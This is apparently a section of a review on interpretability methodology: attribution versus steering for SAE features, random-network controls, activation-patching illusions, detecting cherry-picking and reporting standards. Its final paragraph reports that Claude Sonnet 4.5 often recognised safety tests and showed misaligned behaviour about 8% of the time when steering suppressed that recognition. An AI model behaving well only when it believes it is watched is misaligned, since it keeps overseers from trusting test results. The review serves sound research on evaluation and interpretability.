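The difference in size is well established. Guo and colleagues simulated the gap that sampling noise would produce if the coefficient and the attribution were equal. In all 20,000 simulations for each model, the typical gap was smaller than the one they observed. Both brackets contributed to the observed gap, and each was typically about 40% to 73% of the coefficient's size.

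The evidence for differences in sign is weaker. In the same simulations, noise alone gave opposite signs in about 48% of pairs, at least as large a share as in most of the models. Better evidence comes from the 80 pairs whose coefficient and attribution were both clearly different from zero. Of these, 22 had opposite signs, none of them in Gemma-2-9B. A researcher who raised one of those 22 features because it was associated with correct answers would have made correct answers less likely.

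The attribution had the same sign as the steering effect in all 380 pairs, and almost exactly the same size. This is close to a check of the arithmetic, since a gradient should predict small changes well and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The tests at larger strengths are more informative. At ten standard deviations of the feature's score, the signs still agreed in 379 of 380 pairs. At a strength equal to the feature's maximum activation, they agreed in 93% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model, while the coefficient's sign agreed with the steering effect's in 50% to 76%.

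The attribution was wrong by more than half its own size in 39% to 60% of pairs at five times the maximum, the strength Templeton and colleagues used for many of their printed examples. It was also a poor way to find the most responsive feature at that strength. Guo and colleagues had 28 combinations of model and task, each with several candidate features chosen by a different method. The attribution ranked the most responsive candidate first in all 28 at one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random choice would succeed in about three.

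Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain why such estimates fail and offer a warning sign. A gradient assumes that the output changes in a straight line. For a change δ to the activations, the largest part of the error is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where H measures how the gradient itself changes. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇Y · δ|)

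A score near zero suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means its size or even its sign could be wrong. Adding the term to the estimate corrects much of the error and takes about three times as much computation as one gradient calculation. For large changes, splitting δ into several steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper leaves open how well this works for SAE features.

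### Association as a first filter

Other researchers have also found that features associated with a behaviour often have little effect on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is not Causality*, started from a linear classifier that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. They removed SAE features while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False". Removing features that both matched the classifier's weights and had a large gradient changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only matched the weights changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

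When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested a smaller set on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Part of the original gap also arose because features matched by weight can be inactive, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A selection that took activity into account changed 17.6% of the answers without using the gradient.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes a more complete failure. It selected 300 features by how often they were active and how closely they tracked whether the model was right. Removing them one at a time changed the error in the model's confidence by about 0.01 percentage points on average.

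The experiment in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* is weaker evidence against such rankings. The researchers kept the top 50 features for a task and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. But with 32 sets, a few would probably do better by chance even if the original ranking were slightly better on average.

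Association can still help find candidate features. *CorrSteer* (2025) defends correlation for this purpose because it takes little compute, provided that an intervention then tests the candidates. Guo and colleagues agree that such scores help with discovery, but found that the choice of score matters. When they removed sets of up to ten features on new prompts, the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation or by the coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution had an advantage because it was estimating this same effect. It also did better than FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for features being active together, in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average difference could have been due to chance.

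### What a fixed rule leaves open

If researchers set a rule for choosing features and strengths before they see any outputs, they cannot pick the feature or strength that happened to give the best output. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for a related field, where researchers can also vary models, prompts and settings until they get the result they want. It recommends recording the exact model, prompts and sampling settings beforehand and disclosing any pilot tests.

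Committing in advance to a prediction or a rule for success makes disappointing results harder to hide. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) preregistered a prediction about the geometry of SAE features and found the reverse. Duan's rule for success required improvement on two measures. Outside GPT-2-small, the selected features improved on only one, so Duan had to call those results partial.

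Even a crude fixed rule for strength can prevent selective tuning. *Many Are My Names* (2026) sets each feature's strength by its peak activation, which it describes as a conventional heuristic chosen to keep the output readable. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only about an effect's direction and consistency. They also require the effect to appear both with and without random sampling, which helps exclude a single lucky output. But a feature might still look ineffective because the rule gave it the wrong strength.

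Researchers who follow such rules can still choose what to measure and which result to emphasise. Khan and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance, but their classifier missed many refusals, and they still chose the strongest correlation for the abstract. Guo and colleagues list which analyses they planned and which they added later. They added both the tests at multiples of the maximum activation and the comparison of feature sets later. They also report that a planned prediction about how removed features interact had to hold in three models but held in only one.

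Guo and colleagues used a rule to choose even their printed example. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the probability of "Turkish" was 34.9%. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed the probability, to 35.3%, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The rule considered only tasks on which attribution had beaten FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. Choosing only from successes is still cherry-picking, but readers can allow for it because Guo and colleagues disclosed the condition.

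## Control experiments: untrained networks and dormant directions

Even if researchers disclose how they chose an example, readers need to know how good an example the same method would produce where there is nothing to find. Researchers can test this with a control, applying the same method to a case where the proposed explanation cannot be true. Bolukbasi and colleagues used one when they showed that random directions in BERT had readable top examples as often as neurons did. A more drastic control replaces the whole network with an untrained one.

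### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with random numbers in place of all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals
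- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that the same word got a different vector each time it occurred.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from its top examples, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

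Heap and colleagues plot the scores by layer but do not tabulate them. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlap, while the curve for the version fed noise stays close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random networks score lower than the trained one.

The noise version suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still gives a word the same starting vector every time, and its layers pass much of that information on. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a word even though the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning. One feature from an untrained network had highest-activating examples about trainers at a tennis club, medical training devices and Asics shoes. It responded to the word "trainers" regardless of meaning, but its automatic description began "Nouns denoting people who train others".

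Heap and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics, so its vector x is roughly

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list of mostly zeros and D holds one direction for each entry. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions have changed, but z is still the same sparse list, and an SAE is designed to find sparse lists. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and experiments on artificial data suggested that random networks can add sparse structure. The researchers do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

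They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its top examples. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight. H rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random networks. Some features in the trained models were spread across many tokens and also well described. The trained models had therefore learned more abstract features, although the average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

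### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature started with a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it during training. These features scored 0.88 for interpretability in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

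That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because training can change a feature substantially even if its cosine with its random starting direction is still 0.8. If the starting direction is u, training can move the feature to 0.8u + 0.6w, where w is any direction perpendicular to u. The feature then has a cosine of 0.6 with w, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

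A stricter version, which froze the directions completely, scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. The ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74. But when the task was to recognise a topic from the single best feature, both reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a topic by chance. Finding one feature that fits a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

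### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested thousands of small volumes without correcting for the number of tests.

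In a similar demonstration in AI, Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a fully randomised BERT and averaged its vectors over each sentence. Several of the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple classifier trained on the vectors also predicted the sentiment of other sentences better than chance.

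The correlations may be flukes like the salmon's, since the researchers tested many components. The classifier's success is probably real, because a random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and a word such as "awful" predicts a bad review. But that success doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

To test for learning, Méloux and colleagues repeat the same analysis on B random networks with the same architecture. If T is the trained network's result, such as the accuracy of a classifier, then

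p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) ÷ (B + 1)

The experiment used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 0.095.

| What the classifier predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 20 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from BERT | Every layer is better, with large effects | No layer is significantly better |
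| Parts of speech, from BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better, with much smaller effects |
| Locations of places, from Pythia-160M | The input embeddings are about 100 standard deviations better | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

In the last test, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geographical information. The comparison therefore measures what the later layers add.

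The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment. A layer passed only if it beat all 20 random networks, and BERT's advantage over them tended to grow in later layers. With a standard correction for testing twelve layers, no result could be significant with fewer than 239 random networks.

### Circular analysis

In a circular analysis, researchers use the same data to choose a feature and to measure how good it is. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2009 critique of brain-scan studies whose circular analyses had greatly exaggerated the correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

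In an invented example, a model mentions the sea in 10% of its answers, and none of 200 features affects this rate. A researcher steers with each feature on 20 prompts. On average, two of the 20 answers for a feature mention the sea, but there is a 90% chance that at least one feature has six or more. If the researcher picks a feature with six and reports its score on those prompts, the success rate is 30%, three times the true rate. This result would be significant (p = 0.01) in a test that ignored the other 199 features. On 20 new prompts, the expected number of such answers for the same feature is two.

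Using more prompts reduces the exaggeration without removing it. With 200 prompts per feature, the best of the 200 would typically score about 16%.

Labels can also be circular, if a researcher names a feature after its top examples and then cites those same examples as evidence for the name. Testing the name on new passages from the same dataset would fix this, but it would not have revealed that the top examples of BERT's neurons change from one dataset to another.

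### Changing the output through an unused pathway

An intervention can also work on every new prompt and still be misleading about how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another. If h_A and h_B are the activations on prompts A and B, and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

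h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

If the output changes to suit prompt A, a researcher might conclude that the model uses v to represent whatever differs between the prompts.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Unit h₃ carries the signal. Unit h₁ is disconnected, since it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The table shows the results when the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

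| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant unit passes it to the output. The patch works perfectly for any pair of inputs, but it acts through a unit the network never uses. The unit that normally carries the signal keeps its old value of 1.

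Adding 2 directly to h₂ also changes the output to 5, so steering can have this effect without the disconnected unit. The risk therefore applies to features set far above their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, produce internal states unlike those of the unaltered model. It also notes that some circuit experiments multiplied feature values by up to 15.

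Grant and colleagues argue that whether this does harm depends on the claim. An unusual pathway matters if a researcher claims that the model normally uses a feature to refuse, but not if the claim is only that the feature can make the model refuse.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences with two names in them. For example, a sentence might mention Mary and John and stop just before saying whom John gave some milk to, so the right answer is Mary. They used optimisation to find directions that made the model act as if the two names had been in the opposite order. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

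| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row uses the part read by three attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP vector did not help at all. The researchers tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so overfitting does not explain the MLP result.

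### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the optimisation method, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that sound explanations can fail the same check, in which researchers remove the part of a direction that does not influence the output and see whether the effect remains.

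They apply the check to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. Its direction splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

The vector (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even this direction seems to be an illusion.

The result depends on the length of the direction used for patching. The formula requires a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Patching along the rescaled part gives an output of 5, which removes the discrepancy, whereas Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the parts would make it larger.

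| Direction | Output with the full direction | With only the part that affects the output | With that part rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

However, the check still fails in this network after rescaling, because the misleading direction now passes as well. The network's only output is 2h₂ + h₃, so only one direction can affect it, and copying the value along that direction copies the whole output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between sound and misleading directions is artificial in such a small example. In GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs, the check did separate the two directions.

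Wu and colleagues also make a broader argument, independent of these numbers, that natural activations vary in ways later layers ignore, so a direction the model really uses can overlap with the ignored part. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, pointing out that a misleading direction exists even when the MLP's weights are random, so the direction is unlikely to reflect anything the MLP has learned.

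Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about 50%. But GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would bring those odds down to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one part of the model even if the answer stays the same.

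Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This is circular, because a direction with thousands of adjustable numbers can be fitted to produce one answer. The experiment shows that misleading directions exist, but not that researchers would find them using separate training and test data.

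Both groups expect such directions to be common in MLPs, but they disagree about whether a direction that works this way explains anything about the model.

### How often the wrong pathway is responsible

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how well researchers can detect the problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They could then switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

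In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than guessing at identifying these interventions, even though the interventions might be expected to produce especially unnatural activations. Liu and Chen had more success when they kept each neuron in later layers within the range it has when the model naturally gives the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared.

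This check worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, with average scores of 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance). When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes in one grammar task, but only when the researchers prevented the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. These rates may be too low, since the check can miss unusual combinations. They also come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions, so they don't measure how common illusions are inside MLPs.

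### What each control rules out

Steering experiments also need a comparison with random features from the same SAE, steered at the same strength. O'Brien and colleagues tested an unrelated philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, but did not choose it at random. Two features are steered at the same strength when the added vectors have the same length. Using the same multiple of each feature's maximum activation does not guarantee this.

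The control should also go through the same selection process. A researcher who reports the best of 50 candidates should compare it with the best of 50 random features, because the best of any 50 will usually look better than a typical one.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A network with random weights | The result comes from the text, the architecture or the method of analysis, and not from learning | The model has learned the information but does not use it |
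| Random features at matched strength | Any change of that size would have had a similar effect | The feature works through a pathway that the model does not normally use |
| A held-out dataset | The result is a fluke of the examples used to choose the feature | The feature means something else in other kinds of text, or the intervention uses an abnormal pathway |

The MLP direction in GPT-2 passed the test on held-out sentences, but a control with random weights provided stronger evidence against it. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was larger than the original's.

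## Whether readers can detect cherry-picking, and what authors can report

Controls help researchers check their own examples, but readers see only the examples the researchers chose to print. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outside auditor could detect cherry-picking in these explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a model to make another decision. Detection was so difficult that they recommend rules for producing and reporting explanations rather than trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

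### A definition based on ranking

In their opening example, a model rejects Alice's loan application and Bob has to explain why. One explanation is that the model would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Another is that it would have accepted her if she had been a man. Both are true. Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few attributes as possible, which favours the second, but he gives Alice the first.

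To define what Bob did, let F be the set of models he considers and M the set of methods for generating explanations, with each random seed counting as a separate method. The possible explanations for a case x are

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M}

Bob's stated standard gives each explanation e a score u(x, e). Hinns and colleagues rank the explanations by this score, break ties by a fixed rule, and call e cherry-picked if

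rank(e) > 1

This definition does not depend on intent. Someone who claims to show the best result but prints one at random is cherry-picking, while someone who prints the best of 1,000 results and says so is not.

The definition depends on Bob's real standard, but an auditor knows only the standard he states. In another example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan. The table shows two of the changes that would have led the model to approve the loan.

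| Change | Attributes changed | Distance from the original case |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first change alters fewer attributes, but the second is smaller in distance when every attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both are common standards for judging which change is better, so a provider who wants to hide the role of gender can look at the list, pick the second change and then claim that distance was the standard all along. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

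### What an auditor can find out

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods and standard, with code and seeds | Whether each explanation ranks first by the stated standard |
| Partial | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanations are plausible under the stated procedure |
| Explanations only | The explanations that people received | Almost nothing |

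Hinns and colleagues tested full access on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. Bob generates ten candidates for each person and secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. If he claims to return the candidate closest to the original case, Alice can catch him by rerunning his code. If he claims to change as few attributes as possible, many candidates tie, and she finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases but finds eight in the first 100 for which a better explanation existed. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would include none of these about 43% of the time, and she would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

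Random variation between runs can hide cherry-picking from readers with only partial access. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any attribute, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer attributes on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better by Bob's stated standard. This can happen because the method stops at the first explanation that works, and the restriction sometimes prevents useless changes. Changing the random seed often affected the results more than the restriction did.

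These tests used general measures of quality, such as how many attributes changed and how realistic the result was. Alice might do better by counting how often the explanations mention a sensitive attribute. If an unrestricted run would change a sensitive attribute in only 1% of explanations, the chance of finding no such change among 500 would be less than 1%. Bob could reply that he left out attributes that applicants cannot act on. That rule is reasonable, but he would be admitting that he had used it without stating it.

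Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot rule out cherry-picking if any model, method or standard is possible. Finding one better explanation is enough to show that a researcher cherry-picked, but ruling it out would require checking every explanation the researcher could have given. Even with full access, an auditor who reproduces the results exactly confirms only that the stated procedure produces them. The researcher may have tried other models, seeds and standards without reporting them.

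### What carries over to features

For a steering paper, E would contain every combination of feature, strength, prompt and sample that the researchers could have printed. Researchers can omit results just as easily here. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower sweep, steering scored better under one kind of average, and leaving the model alone scored better under another. A researcher who saw both results before choosing an average could justify either conclusion. Many papers give no standard for choosing the examples they print, so readers can't tell where those examples rank.

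Selection can do more damage in steering research because a striking output may be an accident, whereas all of Bob's explanations are true. But readers with access to the model can test a feature on new prompts, even if they don't know how the authors chose the old ones. Alice can't run a similar test, because she needs an explanation of one past decision. If steering succeeds on 40% of new prompts and a paper prints ten successes and no failures, its authors almost certainly selected them, since ten successes in a row would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times.

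Hinns and colleagues recommend choosing seeds in advance, combining results across several seeds, and stating the computing budget as a number of evaluations. All three would work for steering. They also call for each industry to agree on standard procedures, which is harder to apply to a research field whose methods change every few months.

### Earlier demands for better evidence

Researchers criticized the use of chosen examples in interpretability before SAEs were applied to language models. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that judging results by eye can lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally". They advised researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to show where an example lies in the distribution it came from. As a caution, they cited a neuron that became well known for tracking sentiment. Other researchers later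 removed it and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a hypothesis. Nobody could refute the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of a network. The claim that such neurons should exist if they are important is testable, but finding some would show little about what they do. A much stronger hypothesis is that removing neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This hypothesis also includes a result that would favour a rival explanation. By this standard, an existence proof is weak evidence even if the example is real.

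Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They support this by citing methods that work well on only a fraction of examples, but they do not count how many papers cherry-pick. They argue that cherry-picking makes methods look too good and may push the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes. They ask researchers to test methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to say explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases. A study of circuits, for example, should also try to explain randomly chosen neurons within them.

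Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, similarly ask authors who make causal claims to list the assumptions under which an intervention supports their explanation, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway. They report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on these assumptions. However, the people who coded those papers read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. An audit of ten papers did search the main text and found no such section, although six discussed some assumptions.

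### A proposal for continuous auditing

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of a paper at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, and software would track which evidence each claim depends on. Their guideline against cherry-picking is to test on random or complete sets of data and report the failures.

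Two peer-reviewed studies gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn a mathematical operation, and a third found that both were partly right. Neel Nanda, who worked on the first study, recalls in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that he predicted the network's algorithm before the main evidence came in. The evidence seemed to confirm his prediction, but follow-up work found a different explanation. Making a prediction in advance protects against cherry-picking, but the evidence can match the prediction even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

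Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors collect the exact model, code, seeds and test data, inspect the prompts, and reproduce the main results on new ones. They find no problems until they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". Suppose an intervention raises that probability from 10% to 20%, but also raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 10% to 40%. The researchers' measure would double, even though the model would now be more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.

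This audit would catch a misleading measure, but none of its steps involves checking how many parts of the model the researchers tried before choosing which to report. The platform would also need many active reviewers, a way to verify their expertise, agreement on who sets the guidelines, and enough computing power to check large models. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users or tested the idea.

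### A reporting list, filled in

Publishing the code does not reveal discarded attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports a simulation that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed, publish working code for all three, and present the agreement as a robustness check.

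The search through an SAE's dictionary can be just as large. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that when researchers examine thousands of features, the usual ways of validating them do not limit the share of false discoveries.

Some authors already report how they searched. The Anthropic teams mentioned earlier disclosed how they chose their prompts. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes ranking features by their average activation on their top 50 image patches, keeping 100 for inspection, and choosing eight by hand because they were varied and easy to interpret. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) separates the analyses its authors registered in advance from those they added later. Before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400, they wrote down three possible outcomes and how they would describe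 each.

The table below is a complete entry for an invented study of whether a beekeeping feature can make a model bring up bees while still answering the user's question.

| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and feature | An open chat model with 8 billion parameters; layer 16; an SAE with 65,536 features; feature 40112 |
| Features inspected | We read the top examples of all 42 features with "bee", "honey" or "hive" in their labels, and steered with the 15 that seemed relevant |
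| Selection rule | The feature and strength with the most successes on the tuning prompts; we wrote this rule before steering |
| Definition of success | The answer mentions bees and addresses the question, according to a language model that does not know which answers we steered; we reworded its instructions once, after 40 tuning answers |
| Strengths and unit | We added 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 times the feature's direction (length 1) at every token; the residual stream's average length on the tuning answers was 20, and the feature's maximum activation in 10 million tokens of web text was 5 |
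| Chosen strength | 8, which is 0.4 times the average length and 1.6 times the maximum activation |
| Tuning prompts | 20 prompts with 5 samples each, for every feature and strength (10,500 answers); the best combination succeeded 46% of the time |
| Evaluation prompts | 100 new prompts with 5 samples each; 38% success with steering (95% interval 31–45%, resampling whole prompts) and 1% without |
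| Random features | 15 features drawn from the same SAE, with the same strengths and selection rule; the best succeeded on 3% of tuning answers and 1% of evaluation answers |
| Failures | Of 500 evaluation answers, 205 did not mention bees, 80 mentioned them but ignored the question, and 25 were repetitive |
| Printed answers | Five drawn at random from the 500, beside five from the best random feature, plus one we chose because it was funny |

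The entry shows that this feature makes the model bring up bees far more often than comparable random features do, but most answers still fail. Success fell from 46% to 38% on new prompts, as expected after choosing the best of 105 combinations of feature and strength. A paper that printed only the funny answer could have left readers expecting success nearly every time, even if everything it said about the experiment was true.

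Readers cannot verify that the researchers inspected only 42 features, but someone who had inspected 400 would now have to lie about it, when before they could have left the number out. Anyone with the model can also rerun the evaluation prompts. The program that runs such an experiment could save most of these numbers automatically, so the main extra work is steering with the random features.

### The cost to exploration

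A researcher trying features one after another may not know in advance what to look for or how to define success. Having to fill in the whole table could discourage the browsing that led to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an "indispensable first step". Räuker and colleagues accept that interpretability methods can generate hypotheses, but object to treating those hypotheses as conclusions.

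*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that researchers can still report surprising results if they label them as exploratory, though it takes seriously the worry that preregistration stifles surprise. A surprise labelled this way and then confirmed in a planned experiment, it argues, is more credible than one presented as if the researchers had expected it. The label can be short. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives the rule for choosing which SAE features to plot, calls the result an "in-sample exploration" and reports no p-values for it. For a feature found by browsing, one sentence would be enough, such as "We tried about 50 features over two days, and this was the most striking." The full table is necessary only when authors claim that the feature works reliably or that features in general do.

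Other researchers think critics undervalue what interpretability has achieved with its current practices. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to continue in the "creative, chaotic way" it has so far. He lists improvements that came from studying networks' inner workings, including a better image classifier in 2013 and, more recently, new designs for language models. These examples show that exploration can produce useful results, but he leaves out unsuccessful projects, so readers can't tell how often it does. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to its goal of making AI safer, and that most gains in safety seem to have come from other methods, such as testing how models behave.

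Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then testing the resulting insight on a task with an objective outcome. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. This result is more useful than a striking quotation because it changed Anthropic's estimate of how the model might behave outside a test. But the DeepMind team cautions that in such work it is hard to show that the new behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test, and not from side effects of the steering.
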